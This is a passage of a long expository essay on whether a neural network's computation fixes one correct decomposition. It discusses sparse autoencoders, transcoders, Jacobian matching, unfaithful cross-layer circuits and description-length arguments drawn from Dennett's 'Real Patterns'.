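# Does a neural network's own computation fix one correct decomposition?

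## What it means to say a network has one correct decomposition

A neural network is a program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. Its behaviour comes from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts millions or billions of internal values, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares this work to reverse engineering an engine or software. Researchers split the network into simpler parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposal.

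Researchers can divide the same network in many ways, such as into individual units, patterns of activity across many units, or parts of its learned parameters. Monism about decomposition is the view that at most one such division is faithful to the network, counting divisions that differ only in their labels as the same. Few researchers defend this view outright, but many write as if it were true.

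### The things researchers divide up

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of other numbers, called weights or parameters, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The result becomes the next layer's input. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that the layers compute on the way to the output are called activations, and they change with every input. A neuron is a single position in a layer's list of activations.

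Early work in the field treated single neurons as the natural parts of a network. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning roughly that they respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires that two distinct concepts each produce a large activation in the neuron and that intervening on those activations influences the behaviour associated with both concepts. Such a neuron makes a poor part because no single description covers what it does.

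Researchers therefore turned to features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object that "feature" can refer to: neurons, directions in the space of activations, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the word sometimes means something inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Here a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction (a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons). According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few of them are active at a time.

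A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate model that divides up the activations at one place in the network. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of values f₁, f₂, and so on, most of which are zero. Its decoder then approximates x as a weighted sum of learned directions, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b, where each d is one entry in the dictionary and b is a constant. Researchers call these entries latents, to avoid assuming that each one is a feature of the network. Training penalises errors in the approximation and the use of too many entries at once. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries that ranged from 768 to 98,304 entries.

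A transcoder divides up what a layer does to its input. Researchers train it to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, using only a few active entries of a large dictionary at a time, so that it can replace the layer. Each entry detects one pattern in the input and adds another to the output, so it looks like a small step in a computation. But a transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it replaces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that this makes it hard to connect a transcoder's account to the weights and nonlinear functions the layer actually computes with.

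All the weights of a network can be strung together into one long vector. A parameter decomposition aims to write this vector as a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. Each component is a candidate for one mechanism of the network. A component can have non-zero entries in several layers, so components need not follow the boundaries between neurons or layers.

These methods can produce different decompositions of the same network, and so can a single method run with different settings. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small sparse autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both rebuild the activations, but they identify different features. The penalty on active entries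 favours the nine, because a blue square then needs one active latent instead of two, even though the six are, by stipulation, the fundamental features.

### The monist argument

No single source sets out the case for monism step by step, but the following reconstruction fits what many researchers say about their aims.

1. A trained network carries out one definite computation on any given input.
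2. A decomposition of the network is faithful only if its parts are the parts of that computation.
3. Two incompatible decompositions cannot both meet this condition.
4. Therefore, at most one decomposition of the network is faithful.

A network's fixed weights and its input together determine every multiplication and addition it performs, so it is hard to dispute that the network carries out a definite computation. Facts about that computation can go beyond the answers it produces. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person might do these sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. It would be a mistake to say that the network carries digits, even though both procedures give the same totals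 and a table of correct answers would fit either description.

The example also shows why, in this argument, a faithful decomposition must do more than match the network's outputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates these requirements on a scale of claims about features. One level, functional substitution, requires only that the rest of the model behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces the real activations. The highest level, mechanistic faithfulness, requires an account to predict correctly how changes that weren't used to fit it would affect both the network's internals and its behaviour.

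The argument also needs a definition of "incompatible", or it would rule out too much. A description of a car in terms of its engine and gearbox does not conflict with one in terms of metal and rubber. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts two explanations as incompatible only if they share the same explanatory goal and the same way of simplifying the network, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. On this definition, a monist can accept both a coarse description and a fine one. It is less clear whether six latents for colours and shapes conflict with nine for their combinations. They conflict if each set is supposed to be the complete list of basic features, but may not if one is a more detailed summary than the other.

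### Relabellings that do not count

Some decompositions differ only in bookkeeping. They may list the parts in a different order, since nothing in the network makes a feature number 12 rather than number 700. They may also differ in scale. A part of an activation has the form z·a, a strength multiplied by a direction, and doubling z while halving a leaves the product unchanged, as does multiplying both by minus one. Mathematical results in this area therefore identify features only "up to" such changes. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work on sparse dictionaries as identifying a set of features up to permutation and scaling, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also allows extra entries that are always zero. Méloux and colleagues, who describe networks as arrangements of logic gates, do not count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new explanation.

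If one dictionary has separate directions for "blue" and "square", and another has the sum and difference of those directions, the two differ by more than their labels, because renaming can't turn one into the other. Renaming can't account for splitting either. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier finding in which one latent for base64 text (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters) was replaced in a larger dictionary by three, which responded to letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. The two lists don't match one to one, so a monist has to say that at least one of them is wrong, or that they describe the network at different levels of detail.

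### Existence, uniqueness and discovery

The conclusion of the argument is that a network has at most one faithful decomposition. Someone who believes that large networks have no real parts can accept this, because it allows for there being none. Whether there is at least one is a separate question. Bushnaq and colleagues partly assume that there is, because they assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Without that kind of modularity, they say, nobody could separate a network into functional units. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as resting on a belief that networks admit a mechanistic description which humans can understand. This is also a belief about existence, and it could be true even if there were two such descriptions.

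A network could also have one faithful decomposition that nobody can find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple case. If two true features always occur together in the collected activations, no method that learns only by rebuilding those activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. There may still be a fact about which features the network has, since other inputs or the weights might separate the two. Even if a method returned the same directions on every run, that would not prove they are the network's own parts, because recovering a direction does not show how, or whether, the network uses it.

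Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, separate the questions of existence, uniqueness and discovery more clearly than most. They assume, without trying to prove it, that a language model represents each text as a sum of a few feature directions drawn from a large stock. They then prove that if such a stock exists, and its features occur in rich enough combinations, no different dictionary can describe the representations exactly and just as economically. Only the order of the entries can vary, because the definitions fix the length of each direction and forbid negative strengths. They also prove that, under added conditions, sparse autoencoders of increasing size recover more and more of these "atomic" features, starting with the most common.

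This is about as close as the literature comes to explicitly defending one true set of features, and even here the claim is conditional. Peng and colleagues remark that a reader might take the strength of the uniqueness theorem as evidence against the postulate. The theorem also concerns representations (the activations), so a monist about the whole computation would still have to show that the steps between one set of activations and the next divide in only one way.

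Leask and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units can be divided further). Their experiments suggest that smaller sparse autoencoders miss information, while latents in larger ones often break down into simpler latents. For example, a latent for Einstein combined "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to find canonical units, but the researchers say they are uncertain whether such units exist.

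### From one process to one set of parts

The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "the parts of that computation". The full list of weights and operations is one exact description of the network, but the process it describes may still divide into parts in more than one way.

For example, suppose a layer receives two numbers and passes them on unchanged. One decomposition has a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second. Another has a part that writes the average of the two numbers to both outputs, and a part that takes half the difference, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second. For the inputs 5 and 3, the averaging part contributes 4 and 4, the difference part contributes 1 and −1, and the totals are 5 and 3. Both pairs of parts add up to the same weights, as do infinitely many other pairs, although the layer carries out only one computation.

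A monist might reply that the computer really does multiply by the individual weights, so only the copying parts correspond to something that happens. This would give a unique answer, but most interpretability researchers don't want it, because applied to a whole network it leads back to a list of neurons and their weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that a neuron-by-neuron description is accurate, but reject it because it is needlessly long and its parts are polysemantic. They conclude that it "fails to carve the network at its joints". Treating the entire network as a single component also gives an exact description, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that without some demand for simplicity, one could accept that as a complete decomposition.

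Accuracy alone therefore does not select the parts, so another criterion is needed. In the two-number layer, one could prefer the division that needs the fewest active parts on each input. If the layer only ever receives two equal numbers, this rule favours the average and the difference, since the difference part then contributes nothing. If one of the two numbers is always zero, the rule favours the copying parts. The choice now depends on the inputs as well as the weights. A monist can accept this by counting the inputs a network was trained on among the facts about it. But the rule does not follow from the claim that the network computes one thing, so the monist has to defend it separately, whether by appeal to the causal process inside the network, the length of the description or the structure of the weights.

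### How far researchers assume the view

Much of the evidence that researchers assume monism comes from their wording. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", a phrase that goes back to Plato and suggests that the joints exist before anyone cuts. They also report broad agreement that how to "correctly decompose" networks into atomic units remains a central problem. Williams and colleagues quote similar language from Bereska and Gavves's 2024 review of the field, which refers to "the true, disentangled features" and "ground truth network features". Williams and colleagues call the assumption the "One True Decomposition" and reject it, arguing that the best choice of parts may depend on the purpose of the explanation.

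A paper can use the term "ground truth" without assuming that a network has one correct decomposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* refers to "ground truth monosemantic features" throughout its setup, but these features are stipulated as part of a mathematical model. Toy networks that researchers build to contain known mechanisms also have a ground truth by design. Calling something ground truth is a substantial claim only when nobody designed the network to contain it.

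Méloux and colleagues found a different sign of the assumption in the wording of six earlier works on circuits. An appendix to their study, which reports many incompatible explanations for very small networks, lists phrases such as "the curve circuit", "discover the circuit" and "the circuit responsible for computing this task". As far as they know, uniqueness is never stated as an explicit assumption in this literature, and they read the wording as a sign that authors take it for granted. The definite article is fairly weak evidence by itself. People also say "the way to the station" when there are several ways, and "the circuit" can simply mean the circuit under discussion.

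When sparse autoencoders of different sizes return different latents, many researchers see a defect in the method. As Williams and colleagues observe, this reaction makes sense if a ground truth decomposition is assumed to exist and is still waiting to be found. Someone who expected several good decompositions would have less reason to be troubled. Sharkey and colleagues call it undesirable that the latents depend on the autoencoder's training data, given the early hope that the method would identify a network's fundamental units of computation, but they add that researchers disagree about whether the splitting of latents is really a problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and warns that analyses "will be doomed" if they start from incorrect assumptions about a network's basic units, which presupposes that some units are the correct ones.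 However, the paper claims to have identified only some of the units that influence behaviour.

Other researchers already reject the assumption, at least for current tools. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions against treating a sparse autoencoder as revealing "the" unique basis of features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say these features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity and are underdetermined as mechanisms. They advise researchers to treat the choice between neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis to test. This advice is compatible with monism, since a hypothesis can turn out to be true, but it rules out assuming monism from the start.

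Researchers who work on parameter decomposition make some of the boldest claims about a network's mechanisms, but they are also among the most careful to qualify them. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that uses one mechanism to store the knowledge that the sky is blue. They contend that "a single vector in parameter space" implements this mechanism, even though it may be spread over many neurons in several layers. Yet they introduce the search for such mechanisms with the proviso "if such mechanisms exist". Bushnaq and colleagues are more explicit. They write that components with all the properties they look for would be strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in their first footnote that one would first have to accept philosophically that such mechanisms exist in networks other than toys. Accepting that they exist still leaves open whether a second set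 of components, incompatible with the first, might have all the same properties.

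## The argument from the causal process inside the network

A decomposition usually comes with the causal claims that one part computes something, that a later part uses it, and that the output would change if either part were missing. These claims are true or false of a particular network, so the network's causal process might determine which parts are correct, even though accuracy alone could not.

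### Same result, different steps

Two sorting programs show how this could work. Selection sort finds the smallest number in a list, swaps it into first place, and then repeats the search on the remaining places. Insertion sort goes through the list from left to right and moves each number left past every larger one. Given 3, 4, 1, 2, both programs return 1, 2, 3, 4, but through different intermediate lists. Once the 1 is in first place, selection sort has 1, 4, 3, 2 in memory, while insertion sort has 1, 3, 4, 2.

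Suppose an experimenter pauses each program at that point and overwrites the 1 with a 9. Selection sort has finished with the first place, so it returns 9, 2, 3, 4. Insertion sort still has to move the 2, which passes the 4, the 3 and the 9, so it returns 2, 9, 3, 4. The experiment distinguishes the programs even though they return the same list for every input. Which program the machine runs was already a fact about the machine before anyone intervened.

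The causal version of monism extends this reasoning to networks. A network passes through a definite series of activations, and researchers can overwrite any of them and record what follows. If two decompositions imply different results for the same experiment, at least one of them is wrong about the network, even if both match its normal output. The monist concludes that only one decomposition could correctly predict every experiment. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when interventions on a network and on a simpler algorithm have matching effects, makes the comparison precise, though it has limits.

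*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) applies the sorting comparison to transcoders. Since many algorithms can sort a list, Olah asks why anyone should expect a transcoder to reproduce a layer's outputs by the layer's own method. A transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different method and so misrepresent how the layer works. Sparse autoencoders did not raise this question in the same way, because they only describe what the activations contain. A poor choice of features in an autoencoder makes the network harder to understand but does not misrepresent how it works.

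In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a language model's neurons with transcoder features. Then, for one prompt at a time, they froze some of the model's other operations and added corrections for the transcoder's errors, so that every activation and output on that prompt matched the original exactly. They still did not conclude that the replacement and the original used the same mechanisms. To check this, they test whether the replacement responds to perturbations as the original does. They compare the exact match to a mathematical approximation that agrees with a curve at one point but diverges from it on either side.

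### A memorised point that the network never memorised

Olah's toy network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It does this with two neurons for each position:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if xᵢ is −0.4, the first neuron contributes 0 and the second contributes 0.4. The formula fully specifies this network's mechanism, so nobody has to guess at it.

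Olah first trained a transcoder on random inputs, in which each entry was either zero or a number between −1 and 1. The transcoder recovered almost exactly the two neurons for each position. He then changed the training data and left the network alone. In 5% of cases, the transcoder now received the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). It learned an additional feature of this form:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

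Here p·x is the sum of the first three entries of the input, λ sets how strongly the feature responds to that sum, and b is a threshold. The feature detects p and writes p to the output. The network contains no such feature and handles p by the same rule as any other input.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature matches the network on p, the point it memorised. The first three entries of p add up to 3, subtracting 2 leaves 1, and the feature returns 1 × p. For the input (1, 1, 0.5, 0, …), the sum is 2.5, so the feature returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, …), while the network returns (1, 1, 0.5, 0, …). Lowering one input has lowered three of the feature's outputs but only one of the network's. For −p, the network returns p again, while the feature returns zero because the sum is −3. These results are for this feature alone, and other features in a trained transcoder could make up for some of the errors.

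The memorising feature forms because it reduces the number of active features. The network's own method uses three active neurons on p, one for each non-zero entry, while the memorising feature handles p alone. Olah found that both the repeated point and the penalty on active features were necessary, and that the product of the two determined whether the feature formed. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three positions also rotated so that they no longer activated on p. The sparsity penalty is supposed to reveal the network's parts, but on p it replaced three real parts with one that the network doesn't have.

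Only a comparison with the network shows that the feature is false here. Large language models very likely do memorise some of their training text, and a faithful transcoder for a model that did would need features like this one.

### Comparing responses to small changes

The comparison Olah proposes uses the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The table below gives the Jacobians of the network and of the memorising feature at p, for the first three positions. Each cell lists one output's responses to inputs 1, 2 and 3.

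| | Network | Memorising feature (λ = 1, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

At p, the network and the memorising feature give the same outputs. But each of the network's outputs depends only on its own input, while each of the feature's outputs depends on all three inputs. If all three inputs rise by 0.1, the network's outputs rise to 1.1 and the feature's rise to 1.3.

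Jacobian matching also penalises this difference during training. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 even though the output error is zero. Computing both tables for a real layer would take a lot of computation, so Olah compares the responses to a change in a random direction v, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. For v = (1, −1, 0), the network's outputs change by (1, −1, 0), but the feature's outputs do not change because the 1 and −1 cancel in its sum.

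In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising feature, though the features for the first three positions stayed slightly rotated. Olah presents the result as a sign that progress is possible rather than as a finished method. A transcoder can still match the Jacobian spuriously by adding features with large weights and high thresholds. The large weights give these features a strong effect on the Jacobian, while the high thresholds keep them barely active, so some sparsity penalties hardly penalise them.

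The Jacobian has an advantage over the weights as a record of the mechanism. Reordering or rescaling a layer's neurons can change the layer's weights without changing what it computes or its Jacobian. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum of contributions from the active neurons, so it also shows which neurons act together on each input.

Nevertheless, Olah would not want a transcoder to match the Jacobian of a real language model perfectly, because he believes that such models are in superposition. Suppose that ten neurons together represent one feature and each also helps to represent others. When the feature is active, the layer's Jacobian should contain one strong response that belongs to it and nine weak ones that belong to the other features. Olah regards the weak responses as an artefact that a good account can leave out.

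This position is reasonable, but it weakens the appeal to the causal process. The weak responses are as much a part of that process as the strong one. If a faithful decomposition may omit them, something other than the process must determine which responses belong to a mechanism and which are side effects.

### Tests on language models

Several groups have found the same gap between accurate outputs and accurate mechanisms in larger models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a controlled test in which researchers knew the true features. A transcoder reduced its normalised error to 0.01, but the output directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). An error near zero therefore did not mean that the transcoder had found the right parts. Sparse autoencoders did worse on both measures.

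In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the computation they replace in an 18-layer language model. Transcoders appeared to become less faithful as they grew. One reason is that a transcoder with few active features can respond to changes in only a few independent directions. The memorising feature is an extreme case, because it responds to every change with a multiple of p. Lindsey and colleagues got a closer match with a replacement in which each active unit applies a whole linear transformation instead of writing in a single direction.

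Lindsey and colleagues also describe a case from arithmetic, in which transcoders represented addition with many specific features, such as one for sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. Lindsey and colleagues call the list of specific cases accurate in some sense, but they think it misses important structure. A monist would need to say whether the list is false or only longer than necessary, and couldn't settle that by comparing outputs.

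In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied the Jacobian test to openly available transcoders. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real layer's. Nearly all of the match came from "neuron features", which closely copy the input and output directions of a single neuron. The other features alone reached only about 0.05. These other features also tended to change when training started from different random values. In one layer, two transcoders with a million features each had only about 22,000 in common, which is roughly the layer's number of neurons when positive and negative activations are counted separately (20,480).

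The test favours neurons to some extent, because a layer's Jacobian is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and so the full list of neurons matches it by construction. The result therefore doesn't establish that neurons are the right parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found features that no single neuron provides. For 75.6% of 1,500 common two-word phrases, they found a transcoder feature whose strongest example contained the phrase, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. They are uncertain whether the model represents these phrases separately. Their results are good evidence against treating every transcoder feature as a mechanism of the network, but weaker evidence about what the mechanisms are.

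Besides making small changes to a layer's input, researchers can change activations inside a model and its replacement and compare the effects on later layers. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. Such experiments can test a replacement because the results come from the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about an experiment in which researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with a "California" one and the model then answered "Sacramento". The features came from a transcoder, but because the original model produced the answer, the transcoder's predictions would probably have failed if it had misrepresented the computation.

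### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder leaves out

An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce the network's activations after every layer. Olah notes that this leaves little room for a different mechanism, just as two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder relaxes this constraint by letting each feature read from one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

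Ameisen and colleagues prefer the cross-layer design because it merges repeated steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activated further Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1. However, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer version does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say its account is unfaithful to the extent that the interaction also happens in the network, but they did not know whether it does.

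Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, removed this uncertainty by building a network by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

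The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are +1 and b and d are −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1, so the whole formula is true. If a equals b, then e and f are both 0, and i has to be 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs and allowed it 32 features in each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. One version used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four combinations of inputs that make the formula true, and each wrote the intermediate results and the final answer directly. The other four detected cases in which one of the XORs was false. The network itself works in two steps, computing the intermediate results from the inputs and then the answer from the intermediate results. The transcoder replaced these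 steps with two one-step circuits, one from the inputs to the intermediate results and another from the inputs straight to the answer. By contrast, the second-layer features of ordinary transcoders trained on the same network read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

In the example where e and g are 1, suppose we set e to zero after the first layer and leave the inputs alone. The second layer now computes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so the answer becomes false. On the transcoder's account, the answer comes directly from the inputs, so it should stay true. Lange and colleagues confirmed that cutting the link between the layers breaks the network. The lookup table therefore gets every output right but is wrong about how the network produces them.

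The researchers argue that the shortcut is not just an accident of one training run. The sparsity penalty discourages active features but adds little when an already active feature writes to more layers. A common version combines all of a feature's output directions into one vector and penalizes its length. A feature that writes to four layers with strength 1 in each has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four features that each write to one layer with strength 1 have a total length of 4. The researchers suggested penalizing each layer separately but had not tried it. Someone who did so while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

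In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained ordinary transcoders had roughly even numbers. In cross-layer accounts of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from the first two layers. Lange and colleagues examined how Gemma completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the cross-layer account, the completion looked like pure memorisation. Ordinary transcoders showed general features for present-tense verbs working together with features specific to words about selling. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had invented.

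This is fairly strong evidence that the verb features do something real, and the cross-layer account had no counterpart for them. But nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. Lange and colleagues accept that the model might use a shallow lookup table here, in which case the ordinary transcoders would have added structure that isn't there. Shabalin and Piotrowski offer some preliminary support for the suspicion about cross-layer features. In two models, they found that the features that wrote most across layers tended to resemble single neurons least. This is only a correlation, however, and they did not test those features' effects by intervention.

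### Whether correct behaviour is enough

The licence example matters partly because the two accounts suggest different behaviour on unfamiliar text. In a discussion of the study, one reader said that faithfulness matters only because of how a model behaves on inputs unlike those used in training, and that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on such inputs. The reader suggested giving the Boolean network inputs other than +1 and −1 to see whether the cross-layer transcoder would fail.

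One of the researchers agreed that the test would be useful but thought that faithfulness required more. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Testing them on new pairs of numbers would not distinguish them, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. Another reader asked whether the circuit mattered, given that a single layer could solve the Boolean task. The researcher replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that the original model took two steps.

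The sorting programs support the researcher's side. They give the same output for every list, so a definition based only on inputs and outputs would count selection sort as a faithful description of a machine that runs insertion sort. But a small change to the reader's position avoids this result. Someone who cares about predictions can also care about what happens when an engineer edits a model or part of it fails, and the two programs lead to different predictions in those cases. A description is then faithful if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions inside the network as well as the network's behavior on new inputs. This is close to the definition Ameisen and colleagues use, and it does not require a description to capture anything about the mechanism that experiments could never reveal.

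### Elimination and uniqueness

These experiments show that a decomposition can match a network's behaviour and still be wrong. This is an important part of the monist's case because it means the choice between decompositions can be more than a matter of taste, but it does not establish that every decomposition except one is wrong.

Each stricter test eliminates candidates that the weaker ones let through, and Olah's network provides another example. The absolute value of x also equals x + 2ReLU(−x). A transcoder with an added linear connection could use this formula, passing x straight through and activating a feature only when x is negative. It would return the same outputs as the network for every input, have the same Jacobian wherever one exists, and need fewer active features. Jacobian matching could not eliminate it, but an experiment inside the network could. If a researcher switches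 off the neuron that computes ReLU(x), the network returns zero for positive inputs, which would not happen if the network passed x straight through.

Some rival decompositions also pass this test. The two-number layer, for example, divides equally well into two copying parts or into an averaging part and a difference part. Subtracting the weights of the second copying part makes the layer turn 5 and 3 into 5 and 0, while subtracting those of the difference part makes it return 4 and 4. Each decomposition correctly predicts the effect of removing its own parts. Because both add up to the same weights, each can also predict the effect of removing the other's parts. An intervention can therefore show that either description is accurate without showing that its parts are the real ones.

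Olah's categories allow for this outcome. He separates mechanistic faithfulness, which he thinks is probably a spectrum, from simplicity, and says one could imagine explaining the same mechanism in several ways. For instance, many separate features might closely approximate a continuous family of features. In his view, an explanation that lacks simplicity makes the network harder to understand but is not necessarily wrong about how it works.

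Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss a similar gap in science. A model can predict a natural phenomenon perfectly without sharing its structure, and they argue that better predictions alone can never supply the missing premise. Interventions give interpretability researchers more evidence than predictions do, because they act on the network itself. But the causal argument still needs a premise that rules out every rival decomposition at once. That premise could specify which interventions count as acting on a single part, or give a reason to expect that only one set of parts will pass every test. Neither follows from the fact that the network goes through one series of activations.

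## The argument from the shortest description

Several decompositions of a network can predict the same interventions, so we need a criterion other than experiment to choose between them. An obvious candidate is length. Scientists usually prefer the shorter of two descriptions that fit equally well, and the minimum description length principle makes this preference exact by counting the bits each description takes. A monist can then argue that if a network has real parts, the shortest description will be the one that divides the network into those parts, so finding it would identify them.

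### Compression and real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used compression to explain what it means for a pattern to be real. His main interest was whether beliefs are real, but he started with six printed frames of 900 dots each. One program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars. It added random noise in amounts that varied between frames.

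Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a friend. Copying it dot by dot takes 900 bits. The sender could instead describe the bars and then list the dots that break the pattern. It takes about 10 bits to identify one dot out of 900, so nine exceptions take about 90 bits, and the whole message is much shorter than the copy. This message is an example of a two-part code, which has the total length

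L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

D is the data and M is a model of the data, here the bars. L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to recover the data from the model, here the list of exceptions. A more detailed model increases L(M) and usually reduces L(D | M). The principle selects the model with the smallest total. This rules out a model that leaves nearly everything to the exceptions and one that repeats the data.

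For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than a dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. The bars in his noisiest frame fail this test. If noise flips half the dots at random, listing the exceptions takes as many bits as copying the frame, so mentioning the bars saves nothing. He therefore resists saying that the frame still contains the pattern, even though the same program produced it. He also shows similar-looking bars made by a very different process, and says it can be rational to describe them in the same simple way even with good evidence about which process produced them. This is awkward for a monist, who needs the shortest description to reveal the process.

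Dennett's test also allows more than one pattern, because a description only has to be shorter than a full copy of the data. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found regularities in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and expects errors only 5% of the time. Both make money, and both patterns are real. As the philosopher James McAllister notes, Dennett's criteria include projectability (whether a pattern continues to hold in new data) as well as economy, but both patterns meet both criteria. Dennett extends the point to rival interpretations of one person's beliefs, and says there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" with no deeper fact to decide between them. In a footnote he applies it to machines. Two people may agree about everything a device will do but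 take it for two different Turing machines (abstract computers), each of which sometimes makes errors. Dennett thinks there is no answer to which machine it really is.

A monist could reply that Jones and Brown must also count the bits needed to record their errors. If Jones is wrong about a third of 900 dots, an efficient record of his errors takes about 826 bits, while Brown's takes about 258. Brown's message is then shorter unless his pattern takes more than about 570 extra bits to describe. But this settles the matter only if the message has to reproduce the frame exactly. People often don't care which dots are noise, and then the message can leave out the errors.

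Later work in philosophy tried to make Dennett's account more realist. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) judges a pattern by how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having it, and proposes that for a well-instantiated pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. This test is stricter than Dennett's because it applies the demand for brevity to the map between system and pattern, but it still relies on a measure of program length.

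### Defining mechanisms by length

An argument from Dennett's test to monism has to replace "shorter than a copy" with "shortest" and explain why the shortest description would divide the network into its own mechanisms. The usual explanation is that if a network uses only a few mechanisms on each input and reuses them on other inputs, an observer can list the mechanisms once and then say which ones are active each time. An observer who divides the network into parts that cut across the mechanisms has to mention more parts for the same input.

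On this basis, Braun and colleagues consider it reasonable to define a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the total description length of the network's behaviour, per data point, over the training data. They then derive a formula for that length.

The derivation starts with C components of the simplest kind. Each one detects a single pattern in a layer's input and writes a single pattern to its output, which makes it a matrix of rank one. To describe what happens on a given input, one reports how much each component influenced the output. At a precision of α bits per component, a complete list takes Cα bits. If most components had no influence, it is shorter to list only the active ones. Each then needs log₂ C bits to identify it and α bits for its influence:

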